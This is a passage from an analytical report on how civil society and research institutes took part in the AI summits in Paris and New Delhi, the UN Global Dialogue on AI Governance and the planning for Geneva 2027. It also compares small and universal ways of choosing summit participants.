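The match is closest for requests that required money or information and weakest for those that required compulsion. However, the contact group on public interest AI had been meeting since June, three months before the consultation opened, and governments had agreed to the UN panel in September. The organisers may already have been planning many of the items in the left-hand column.

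In her published reply, Bouverot thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit", but she did not name any proposal that she had accepted or rejected. The 11,661 participants would have learned much more from a page listing each request with the organisers' decision.

### Getting into the main event

Complaints about Paris mostly concern the summit itself. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended with some of its partners, mainly from the EU, criticises the hosts in *AI Action Summit* (2025) for inviting only a few civil society groups, and especially few from the Global Majority, and says the programme favoured speakers from technology companies. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil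 society organisations found it extremely difficult to get tickets. The two organisations published separately in the days around the summit's close.

Before the summit, *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a guest article on the OECD's AI website, had forecast a much higher civil society presence, at one third of participants. In a crowd of a thousand, that would be over 300 people. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have included academics and foundations that Access Now would leave out. The two accounts cannot be reconciled without a published guest list.

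The French Presidency said it invited representatives of companies and civil society "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit", and called the process inclusive. A host can reasonably want guests who will work on its projects, but this rule could exclude an institute that thought the projects mistaken, which might have had the most useful advice for ministers.

Komaitis makes two stronger claims that need more care. He writes that governments met behind closed doors on the second day, but the official programme listed a plenary with senior guests from companies, civil society and international organisations. Perhaps a few prominent people got in and most did not. He also writes that only governments contributed to the final statement. National officials did comment on the drafts, but members of the contact groups could still have influenced the first draft.

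Komaitis's view of the preparations was more favourable by the end of the year. *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickok, 2025) credits the Paris process with having "made strides toward inclusivity", partly through its working groups. The two views are consistent if France opened the preparations more widely than the event.

Several people who attended the Paris summit were pleased with it. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that the French had done well at "broadening the tent". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped that Paris would be "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation. Many of the magazine's interviewees thought the fringe events were among the best parts of the week. Griffin valued them because people could speak freely about the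 power of a few large companies, though mostly without the leaders present.

Differences in rank were obvious to participants. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by the New Zealand academic Knott, sorts them into "big cheeses", such as Yoshua Bengio and the OECD's secretary-general, and "smaller cheeses", such as Marcus.

The AI Now Institute's directors, who attended as delegates, thought more tickets might not have solved the problem. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they argue that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations outside the summit. If they are right, an institute could attend every session and still miss the most important decisions. They do not identify the conversations, but European governments and companies announced investments of about €200 billion around the summit that no contact group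 had negotiated.

A survey after one official side event gives some idea of civil society's priorities. For *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) collected proposals from 61 participants, reduced them to ten and asked civil society organisations, think tanks and academic institutions to rank them. Of the 44 that replied, most put limits on AI systems and companies first. A strong role for civil society in governance, including agenda-setting, came fifth, and holding regular summits came last. The researchers recruited through their own networks and acknowledge that the sample is small. Even so, the result suggests that these groups don't care mainly about securing a role for themselves.

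### The channels in New Delhi

India offered more ways to take part than any earlier host. Hickok and colleagues describe official working groups, whose results are on the government's IndiaAI website, as well as expert engagement groups and pre-summit events. Other organisations planned and paid for many of these events, which the government accredited. During the summit week, civil society groups held sessions on the main programme and at satellite events, and the general public could also attend.

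Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* reports that two intergovernmental bodies, the OECD and GPAI, also hosted a side event in New Delhi. Their panel covered AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by auditors and other evaluators. The OECD took part in this way although the summit declaration does not name it.

Hickok and colleagues credit India with including researchers and campaigners from the Global Majority. But they object that the government alone decided the extent of that inclusion, writing that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted". They found little connection between the civil society sessions and the decisions on the main agenda.

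The Partnership on AI independently reached a similar view. In the week of the New Delhi summit, it welcomed the attention to inclusion and the first summit in the Global South, but asked for civil society to have a seat where governments negotiate and draft the official results, as well as on panels. It had sat on the steering committee in Paris and was largely satisfied there. Its criticism of New Delhi is more persuasive because it has less to gain from complaining than an uninvited group would.

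Hickok and colleagues also complain that civil society was shut out on the day of the prime minister's speech, but this claim has weaker support. They were in New Delhi that week and are unlikely to have invented it, but no second account confirms the exclusion or shows how far it extended. They do not say whether it covered universities and UN staff, or whether the organisers gave a reason. Security is an obvious possible reason with so many leaders in one place, though it would not explain why company executives could attend and researchers could not.

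Indian officials presented the summit's openness mainly in terms of scale. The high attendance is a fair response to people who found the Paris summit hard to get into, but visiting the exhibition gave people no additional say over the declaration.

### A project to bring in more voices

Hickok and her co-authors also tried to change the process from within. They work for the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and human rights groups. The two organisations ran a project to get more civil society groups and academics, especially from the Global Majority, into the New Delhi summit.

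The organisers held seven events before the AI Impact Summit, four of which the Indian government accredited. Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists them: Oslo in June 2025, Buenos Aires in October, Cape Town, New Delhi and two in Barcelona in November, and Geneva in December. The organisers note that these events spanned four continents, but four of the seven were in Europe. They may have chosen these cities because international conferences had already brought people there, which saves money on flights, but people in cities such as Nairobi or Lima still had to travel.

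Mago and Tewari summarise the outcomes of the meetings in *Insights Document*. They found that participation "does not always translate into power" and that civil society and academic organisations from the Global South mostly remained in consultative roles. They also found that some groups were absent from global discussions of AI governance altogether: people who work in health, farming and education, mediators and peacekeepers, and the translators and language experts who shape multilingual data. Inviting more think tanks to a summit would not necessarily bring in any of these people.

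The meetings behind the document were discussions designed to bring out priorities for the summit, with people from governments, companies, foundations, international organisations, universities and civil society. Mago and Tewari do not report how many people attended, how they chose them, or how they turned the discussions into findings. They attribute no point to a particular meeting and record no disagreements, so a reader cannot tell whether the finding about power came from every city or from a few outspoken people in one. The document is best read as the considered view of two experienced organisations after talking to many others.

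The project's main events took place during the summit week. On 16 February, close to 300 academics and civil society participants met in a closed forum to share research and prepare. The next day, the project held a public convening as an official satellite event. The Global Network Initiative counted over 400 attendees from more than 55 countries, while *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) reports 500, with about 120 speakers.

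The published breakdown covers fewer people than either total, with 360 by sector and about 319 by region.

| Sector | People | | Region | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 144 | | South Asia | 98 |
| Foundations | 55 | | North America | 71 |
| Government | 46 | | Africa | 56 |
| Industry and its associations | 42 | | Europe | 40 |
| Academia and think tanks | 45 | | Latin America | 21 |
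| International organisations and standards bodies | 10 | | South-East and East Asia | 15 |
| Press and other | 18 | | International, Australia and Pacific | 18 |

More than half of the convening's participants whose region is known came from South Asia, Africa and Latin America, regions with no organisations on the Seoul summit's list of academic and civil society bodies. The convening therefore included perspectives that the early summits lacked, and 46 government participants had a chance to hear them. Still, more participants came from North America than from Africa, and foundation staff outnumbered academics.

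The organisers seem to give two answers about whether any of this changed the summit. In their March article, they describe groups that can speak but have little part in setting the agenda. In its summary of activities, the Global Network Initiative reports a year of close contact with the Indian government and says this made officials more open to civil society. It also took part with its partner in two expert engagement groups, which it says helped shape the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies made at the summit.

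Both could be true, because the companies' commitments were separate from the declaration. An expert group may have had real influence over a technical promise but little over the leaders' text. But each account also suits its audience, since a project report is written to persuade funders that their money achieved something, and an article calling for reform is written to show that there is a problem to solve. India had its own strong reasons to want AI that works in many languages, so the claim about multilingual AI would be stronger if the organisers had published what they proposed and what the companies had offered before that.

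The two organisations continued the work after the summit, joining the UN Human Rights Office and others to hold a meeting for 180 people at the UN's Geneva headquarters in July 2026 (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together, Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance*, 2026). This time the UN office was a co-organiser, which gave the project an intergovernmental partner.

### Money, visas, language and time

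The New Delhi project paid for or otherwise supported the travel of 52 civil society and academic experts, most of them from the Global Majority. Some might have come without this support, but many probably would not have. No comparable figure exists for official travel support at any of the four summits.

Visas are a second obstacle. In *From Delhi to Geneva*, Global Network Initiative asks future hosts for dedicated visa and travel support. CADE makes the same request for participants from the Global South in its *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, which covers a separate process that met in July 2026. Neither document counts the people who missed a meeting because of visa problems. Host governments are well placed to do so, since they issue the invitations and, in most cases, the visas.

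Language receives less attention than it deserves. France published all its official summit information on a website in French and English. Those two languages are adequate for most diplomats and for researchers who publish in English, but less so for a farmers' organisation in Peru or a union in Indonesia. *The AI Action Summit and beyond* recommends live translation and remote participation, and notes that the Paris organisers held webinars to keep civil society informed.

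The same article asks for earlier invitations. Hickok and colleagues also complain that unclear procedures lead to "last-minute engagement efforts". Summit dates were unreliable too. In April 2025, Jeanmaire and colleagues were advising policymakers on an Indian summit that November, but it took place the following February. A ministry can easily adjust to a three-month delay, but a non-profit with one policy officer and a grant that ends in December may have to drop out.

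Staff time may be an even bigger barrier than airfare. A member of the Paris governance group had to follow its work for seven months for an uncertain benefit. Large companies and well-funded institutes can assign someone to this, but a small organisation has to take the time from its other work, much as it does for standards committees.

Outside funding helps with these problems but creates a risk of sponsor influence. The ten sponsors of the New Delhi convening included Google, Amazon, Airbnb, the MacArthur Foundation, Mozilla and the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation that depends largely on public money. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the French public consultation. Company sponsorship did not stop Hickok and her co-authors from criticising the prominence of American technology executives in New Delhi. It could still affect choices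 that are harder to notice, such as which subjects the organisers leave out of the programme.

### Connected witnesses and missing ones

Although there are several accounts, they are not fully independent. The four people who wrote the March article also edited Mago and Tewari's document. Sarkar works at the same Delhi research centre. Komaitis co-organised the Geneva workshop with the two organisations, and his employer, the Atlantic Council, later helped to sponsor the February convening. These writers agree that being present differs from having power, but they largely developed that view together. Global Partners Digital attended the New Delhi meetings, and its *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026) calls the project's aim "both timely and necessary", but praise from a guest adds little independent support. Similarly, The Future Society helped to run the French consultation and then co-wrote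 the survey that built on it.

Access Now and the Partnership on AI are less closely connected to this group, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But they too would gain from a larger role, and people who were content with their access had less reason to publish anything.

The views of people who did not attend are harder to find. Some were not invited, some could not afford the trip, and others presumably thought a summit was a waste of time. Their views might be more negative than those of participants, or just different. The post-Paris survey could have included them, but it recruited respondents through networks of organisations already interested in AI governance.

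Staff of the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU are also almost entirely missing from this literature. They sat in the contact groups or supplied material for them, and they probably know better than any campaigner which suggestions reached the drafters. But the governments that host summits are member states of these organisations, so an official who publicly described being ignored by France or India would be criticising an employer.

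## Small meetings or open ones: comparing the designs

Most complaints about access to the summits concern the choices of a single host. A clearer rule for choosing participants might prevent some of these complaints, but there is no agreement on what the rule should be. In a memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues call for a small group of capable states to deal with the most advanced AI. Okolo and Raji want the countries usually excluded from such groups to help write agreements from the beginning.

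### Four ways to choose participants

Velasco and colleagues compare four models.

| Model | Who takes part | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven | Whoever the host invites, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Quick decisions and guests who suit the agenda | Little continuity, and a risk of apparent favouritism |
| Curated | A set group of states that meet agreed criteria | Focused talks and stronger commitment | A few powerful states may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree on |
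| Blended | A permanent core, plus guests whom the host chooses | Continuity with some new perspectives | Tension between the core and the guests |
| Universal | Every country that wants to come | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions, weak texts and a sprawling agenda |

Choosing the criteria is the hard part of curated membership. The memo lists AI development or regulation as possible criteria. It also lists FLOP, a count of the calculations used to train a model, but with a question mark.

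All four models are rules for which countries take part. A summit could invite every government and admit no research institutes, or invite ten governments and a hundred researchers. Velasco and colleagues treat the inclusion of companies and other outside groups as a separate choice, so an institute that dislikes host-driven selection would not necessarily do better under another model.

### The two-track proposal

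The memo's recommendation combines the curated and blended models. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best current ones. States could qualify for this track through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts, or regulation. Track 2 would include more countries and cover AI's public benefits and wider effects on society, with the host setting the agenda.

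Track 1 would have most of the power. Its members would choose the hosts, run the steering committee and agree on a plan for several years of meetings. They could also propose countries for Track 2. Velasco and colleagues would also leave political declarations mainly to Track 1, although Track 2 could still produce other results.

The memo lists 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is in Africa or Latin America. Kenya is missing even though it helped found the network of AI safety institutes. Brazil also has a reasonable claim to a place, since developing regulation is one of the memo's criteria and Okolo and Raji describe a Brazilian bill that would sort AI systems by risk, require assessments before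 they go on the market and penalise violations.

Switzerland is not on the list either. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, so the Swiss could not have offered Geneva for 2027, even though the memo recommends neutral venues. The list is only a suggestion, and Velasco and colleagues want the criteria reviewed regularly. But existing members would presumably do the reviewing, and they would have little reason to do it quickly.

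Leading AI companies would join Track 1 as well, or observe it if only states could be members. The argument for including them is that a handful of firms build these systems and would have to carry out most of what governments agreed. Research institutes and civil society have no equivalent place. The memo mentions "expert input" into the plan, so an institute would probably contribute a paper on request or lend someone to a government delegation. An institute could join Track 2 more easily, but Track 2 would be the wrong place to seek limits on the most powerful models.

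Some of the authors have a stake in this design. Two of the thirty worked at Google DeepMind, which would be an obvious candidate for a company place. Another, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, and several others came from institutes that attended it. The proposal doesn't guarantee these institutes anything, but they did well under the early format.

None of this makes the proposal wrong, but it needs a better reason for admitting developers but not independent researchers who could question the developers' claims about their own models. Government testers could do some of that questioning, but they depend on companies for early access. Letting a few outside researchers observe Track 1 on the same terms as companies would have few drawbacks.

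### The case for small meetings

A small group can usually agree faster because every extra government may object to a sentence or ask for another topic. A narrow subject also helps. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because its scope was clear.

Small meetings also allow confidentiality. Officials and companies are unlikely to discuss how a model could help someone attack a power grid unless they trust everyone present, which they cannot do in a meeting of 90 delegations.

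Another argument for small meetings is that, if the aim is to change how companies train and release the most capable models, the governments with authority over those companies matter most. Velasco and colleagues add that countries with fewer resources already take part in other global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

Chatham House applied some of this reasoning to New Delhi in a comment published on the third day of the summit. It predicted that the event would not produce any meaningful agreement on governance because it had too many participants and agendas. It recommended "splintering to scale", in which experts or neighbouring countries develop and test a solution in a smaller setting, then take it to a large summit. States good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could promote the results.

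Chatham House argues that meetings led by scientists can make a subject less political and build trust in the findings. Its examples include the International AI Safety Report and the yearly conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Scientists from rival countries attend the conference, and no host government's prestige depends on it.

The prediction was roughly right, since the New Delhi declaration was voluntary and vague. Overcrowding at the exhibition is a less convincing explanation, because governments had settled almost all the wording before the summit opened. The number of governments and the seven themes are more likely causes, though the 28 countries at Bletchley did not produce a binding text either.

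### The case for broad participation

Okolo and Raji argue that the countries that start an agreement decide which problems it will address before others are asked to sign, and that latecomers can usually only accept or reject the result. This matters because many Global Majority countries use AI systems that foreign companies designed using data that poorly represents the local population. These countries' officials and researchers may be the first to notice when a system fails in a local clinic or court.

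Broad participation can also make rules easier to apply. A regulator in Nairobi has more reason to trust a test that Kenyan experts helped design, and is more likely to know how to run it.

Global Majority countries have shown that they can start agreements themselves. Okolo and Raji describe a summit in Rwanda in April 2025 with more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. It produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. The declaration came with an ambitious proposal for a $60 billion fund, though the proposal does not guarantee that the money will be raised.

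The Rwandan summit is also a regional gathering of the kind that Chatham House recommends, yet far more people attended it than attended Bletchley. Head count is therefore a poor measure of whether a meeting is "small". How many governments must agree and how much they already have in common probably matter more.

No African declaration will bind OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as supporters of small meetings can point out, but people in Africa will still suffer if a powerful model helps criminals attack hospitals or banks. The two-track proposal handles this badly because it would send most African governments to the track on public benefits. Kenya has already written fraud tests for AI agents, so its experts can contribute to safety work too.

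Chatham House thinks a global agreement has no chance without the United States and China, but a meeting open to all countries cannot make either one attend or compromise. If negotiators weaken a text until both accept it, smaller countries may gain very little from having taken part.

The Montreal Protocol's later history suggests a way to combine the two approaches. About two dozen countries signed it on the first day, and it eventually reached every UN member. Many developing countries joined only after the existing parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help them pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. A small group can start an agreement that others will accept, but it has to let them renegotiate the terms. Chatham House makes a similar point when it warns that small meetings must avoid "replicating power asymmetries".

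### Did the bigger summits achieve less?

If including more governments weakens results, the later summits should have produced less specific promises than the earlier ones. For each summit, the table lists the largest group of governments that backed a text and one of the summit's most specific results.

| Summit | Governments behind the broadest text | A specific result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
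| Bletchley 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A plan to test models before release | Ten countries, the EU and AI developers |
| Seoul 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Promises to publish plans for severe risks | 16 developers |
| Paris 2025 | About 60 | $400 million for public-interest AI | The backers of one foundation |
| New Delhi 2026 | 90 countries and the EU | Voluntary commitments on multilingual AI | AI companies |

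The safety promises became less prominent as the summits grew, which fits the claimed trade-off. But in every row a smaller group produced the specific result, so a large summit can contain a small negotiation. Small groups do not always keep their promises, as when the developers complied unevenly with theirs after Seoul.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a strong outcome. A safety researcher might put Seoul first, while someone who wants public alternatives to commercial AI would probably choose Paris.

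Four summits cannot settle the question, because too much changed at once. Britain chose a narrow agenda and India a broad one, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the guest list from that of the agenda. Apart from a slight dip in Seoul, each summit was also larger than the last, so anything else that changed over time could explain the pattern. The most important change was in the American government, which became much more hostile to AI regulation when a new administration took office in January 2025.

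The American position also complicates the simplest argument for small meetings. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration, which had many more endorsers. It objected to the content of the Paris statement, so it might well have refused at a smaller meeting too.

Bletchley's two days offer a slightly better comparison, since the host and the week were the same. The smaller group on the second day made the more specific promise, but the British organisers had chosen like-minded governments for it. That existing agreement, rather than the group's size, may explain the more specific promise.

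### Lessons from the climate panel and the G20

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, uses small groups for some stages of a report and opens others to wide participation. Nearly every state is a member, and governments jointly approve the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them, considering expertise and region. Small teams write the chapters. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review the drafts, and the panel publishes their comments with the authors' replies. Finally, governments approve the summary line by line.

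A research institute can take part in the IPCC's work without a host's invitation. It can get its staff nominated, review a draft or attend sessions as an observer, although observers have no say in the final decisions. The AI summits could fairly easily adopt open nominations and published comments for their working groups.

Other parts of the IPCC model would suit AI badly. A full set of reports takes more than five years, mostly because of the reports' length and the approval stage; open nominations and open review add relatively little delay. A few determined governments can also weaken a sentence that everyone has to accept. And because the panel assesses research rather than negotiating what countries must do, its rules are a better guide for scientific reports than for summit declarations.

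The OECD's work for the G20 is a precedent for an intergovernmental body supporting a small group of countries. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so its presidencies often ask the OECD for data, analysis and proposals. Velasco and colleagues present this arrangement as a possible model for a semi-permanent summit team, but acknowledge that it is controversial. The OECD's staff are experienced and can start quickly. However, China, India and South Africa are in the G20 but not the OECD, and may reasonably wonder whose assumptions the OECD's drafts reflect.

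International tax is the best example of both effects. In 2013 the G20 backed an OECD plan to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax, and the main package was ready two years later. G20 countries outside the OECD took part as equals, but most developing countries could not do so until 2016, and they had to commit to minimum standards that others had already agreed on. African governments later led a successful push in the UN General Assembly for a separate tax convention.

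This is very close to what Okolo and Raji object to. The OECD gave the G20 expertise and speed, but the limited membership at the start helped create a rival process. An intergovernmental body supporting the AI summits could reduce that risk by bringing in experts from non-member countries before writing a first draft.

### The UN's open meeting

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the closest existing example of the universal model. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting was open to all UN members and to non-profits, universities and companies that obtained accreditation, but not to people acting only in a personal capacity. The UN also invited governments and outside groups to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, a role with more influence than attending.

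Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Global Network Initiative's earlier *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, but even by that count the Dialogue would be much broader than Bletchley.

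The preparations for the Dialogue were unusually open. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, held months of online, written and in-person consultations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The organisers asked contributors how to structure the Dialogue and whether it added anything to existing meetings. This gave outsiders a chance to influence the agenda, but Aneja and Gupta say it is still unclear how far the organisers will use the suggestions.

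Being admitted did not guarantee a chance to speak. Twelve hours divided equally among 163 delegations and 1,000 organisations would have given each about 37 seconds. CADE reports that civil society coalitions afterwards asked the UN to confirm speakers at least two weeks in advance and to give people who could not take the floor another way to contribute. They also wanted civil society to share developing countries' plenary speaking slots.

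Participants at a follow-up meeting also wanted to know more about how organisers shaped the agenda and used outside contributions, according to the Global Network Initiative. Campaigners made much the same complaint about the summits. Opening a meeting to everyone settles who can attend, but someone still has to set the agenda.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, are more worried about what happens next. The Dialogue cannot turn its discussions into enforceable commitments, and many of the harms it covered were already well documented. They found that the Dialogue seldom made clear which companies or governments were responsible for those harms, and largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. They propose formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, with regional meetings that continue from year to year.

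They also regret the absence of the United States, which had voted against the UN Scientific Panel. This was a serious gap because American companies build many of the most capable models. The Dialogue was open and produced no firm commitments, but that does not prove that openness leads to weak results. Governments did not try to negotiate a declaration there, and the co-chairs published a summary of the discussion. That format would probably have had the same result with 20 countries.

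The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the new co-chairs as the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The role gives Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest member states, a say in the preparations that no AI summit has offered a country of its size. South Korea's diplomats can draw on their government's experience of hosting the Seoul summit.

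### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold its summit seven weeks after the New York meeting. The short gap could help organisers take up unfinished subjects from the Dialogue, and Velasco and colleagues recommended this sort of coordination with the UN. But a small non-profit may have to choose which of the two meetings to attend.

The early Swiss consultation used both a small format and an open one. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines an invitation-only roundtable with 55 written submissions from an online call. Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate the roundtable, so the invited guests could speak directly to officials, while everyone else contributed in writing.

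The two groups agreed on a great deal, including the need for practical tools, better public understanding of AI and less reliance on declarations. But in the lists of global gaps, fair access to computing power for developing countries and the dominance of a few platforms appear only under the written submissions, while lack of investment in Swiss AI appears only under the roundtable. This is weak evidence that an open call brings up subjects that invited experts miss, because the same organisers summarised both sets of views and did not aim for a representative sample.

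Contributors also asked for transparency about who sets the agenda, how the host selects participants and what becomes of their suggestions. The government has answered part of this. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes a series of events called "Road to Geneva", with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. It says the summit will bring together all these groups and international organisations, but does not explain how the government will choose attendees.

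Fabiola Gianotti, the summit's delegate, ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that is both an intergovernmental body and a research institute. That experience may help her give scientists more than a ceremonial role, although a fair procedure should not depend on who holds the post.

The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It has promised that sponsors will not influence the strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise addresses one worry about earlier meetings, and outsiders could check it more easily if the government published the sponsors' names and contributions next to the list of speakers.

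Switzerland has also asked others to be more open. At the UN Dialogue, Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, calling for truly multistakeholder processes and saying the UN should lead by example, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He said the participation of developing countries would be a priority in Geneva. The most useful test of this will be whether officials and researchers from those countries can comment on a draft before the other governments settle it.

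The Swiss president has said his country looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the expected host in 2028, according to Digital Watch. This is a modest step towards the joint planning that Velasco and colleagues proposed. It could help institutes whose projects take longer than a year if the two hosts agree on some subjects in advance.

### Britain's compact and China's organisation

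Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could give research institutes and government testers an important role, depending on who chooses and pays the checkers.

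The G20 is close to the curated model, although its members qualified through economic weight rather than AI expertise. It consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Twelve of the 16 members that Velasco and colleagues suggested for Track 1 belong to it in their own right, including the United States and China. It also includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so it would be a more representative place to negotiate than Track 1. Most African countries would still have to rely on the African Union's single seat.

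Think tanks and civil society groups send recommendations to governments through their own forums around the G20, Think20 and Civil20, but they do not negotiate the leaders' text. Britain could improve on this by publishing a draft of the compact early and inviting comments from countries and institutes outside the G20. Otherwise, it risks repeating the problem with the tax rules.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a permanent world AI cooperation organisation, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. An organisation with members and a secretariat could offer smaller countries more continuity than a summit that moves every year. It could also let them help set the rules if they joined while governments were still negotiating its charter.

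Location would matter as well as membership. Velasco and colleagues warn that whoever hosts a permanent secretariat may gain influence over it. American officials could distrust an office in Shanghai, much as China might distrust one at the OECD. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the AI summits of summer 2026. A new organisation might therefore attract many countries that feel left out of Western-led groups but still lack the United States, which has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
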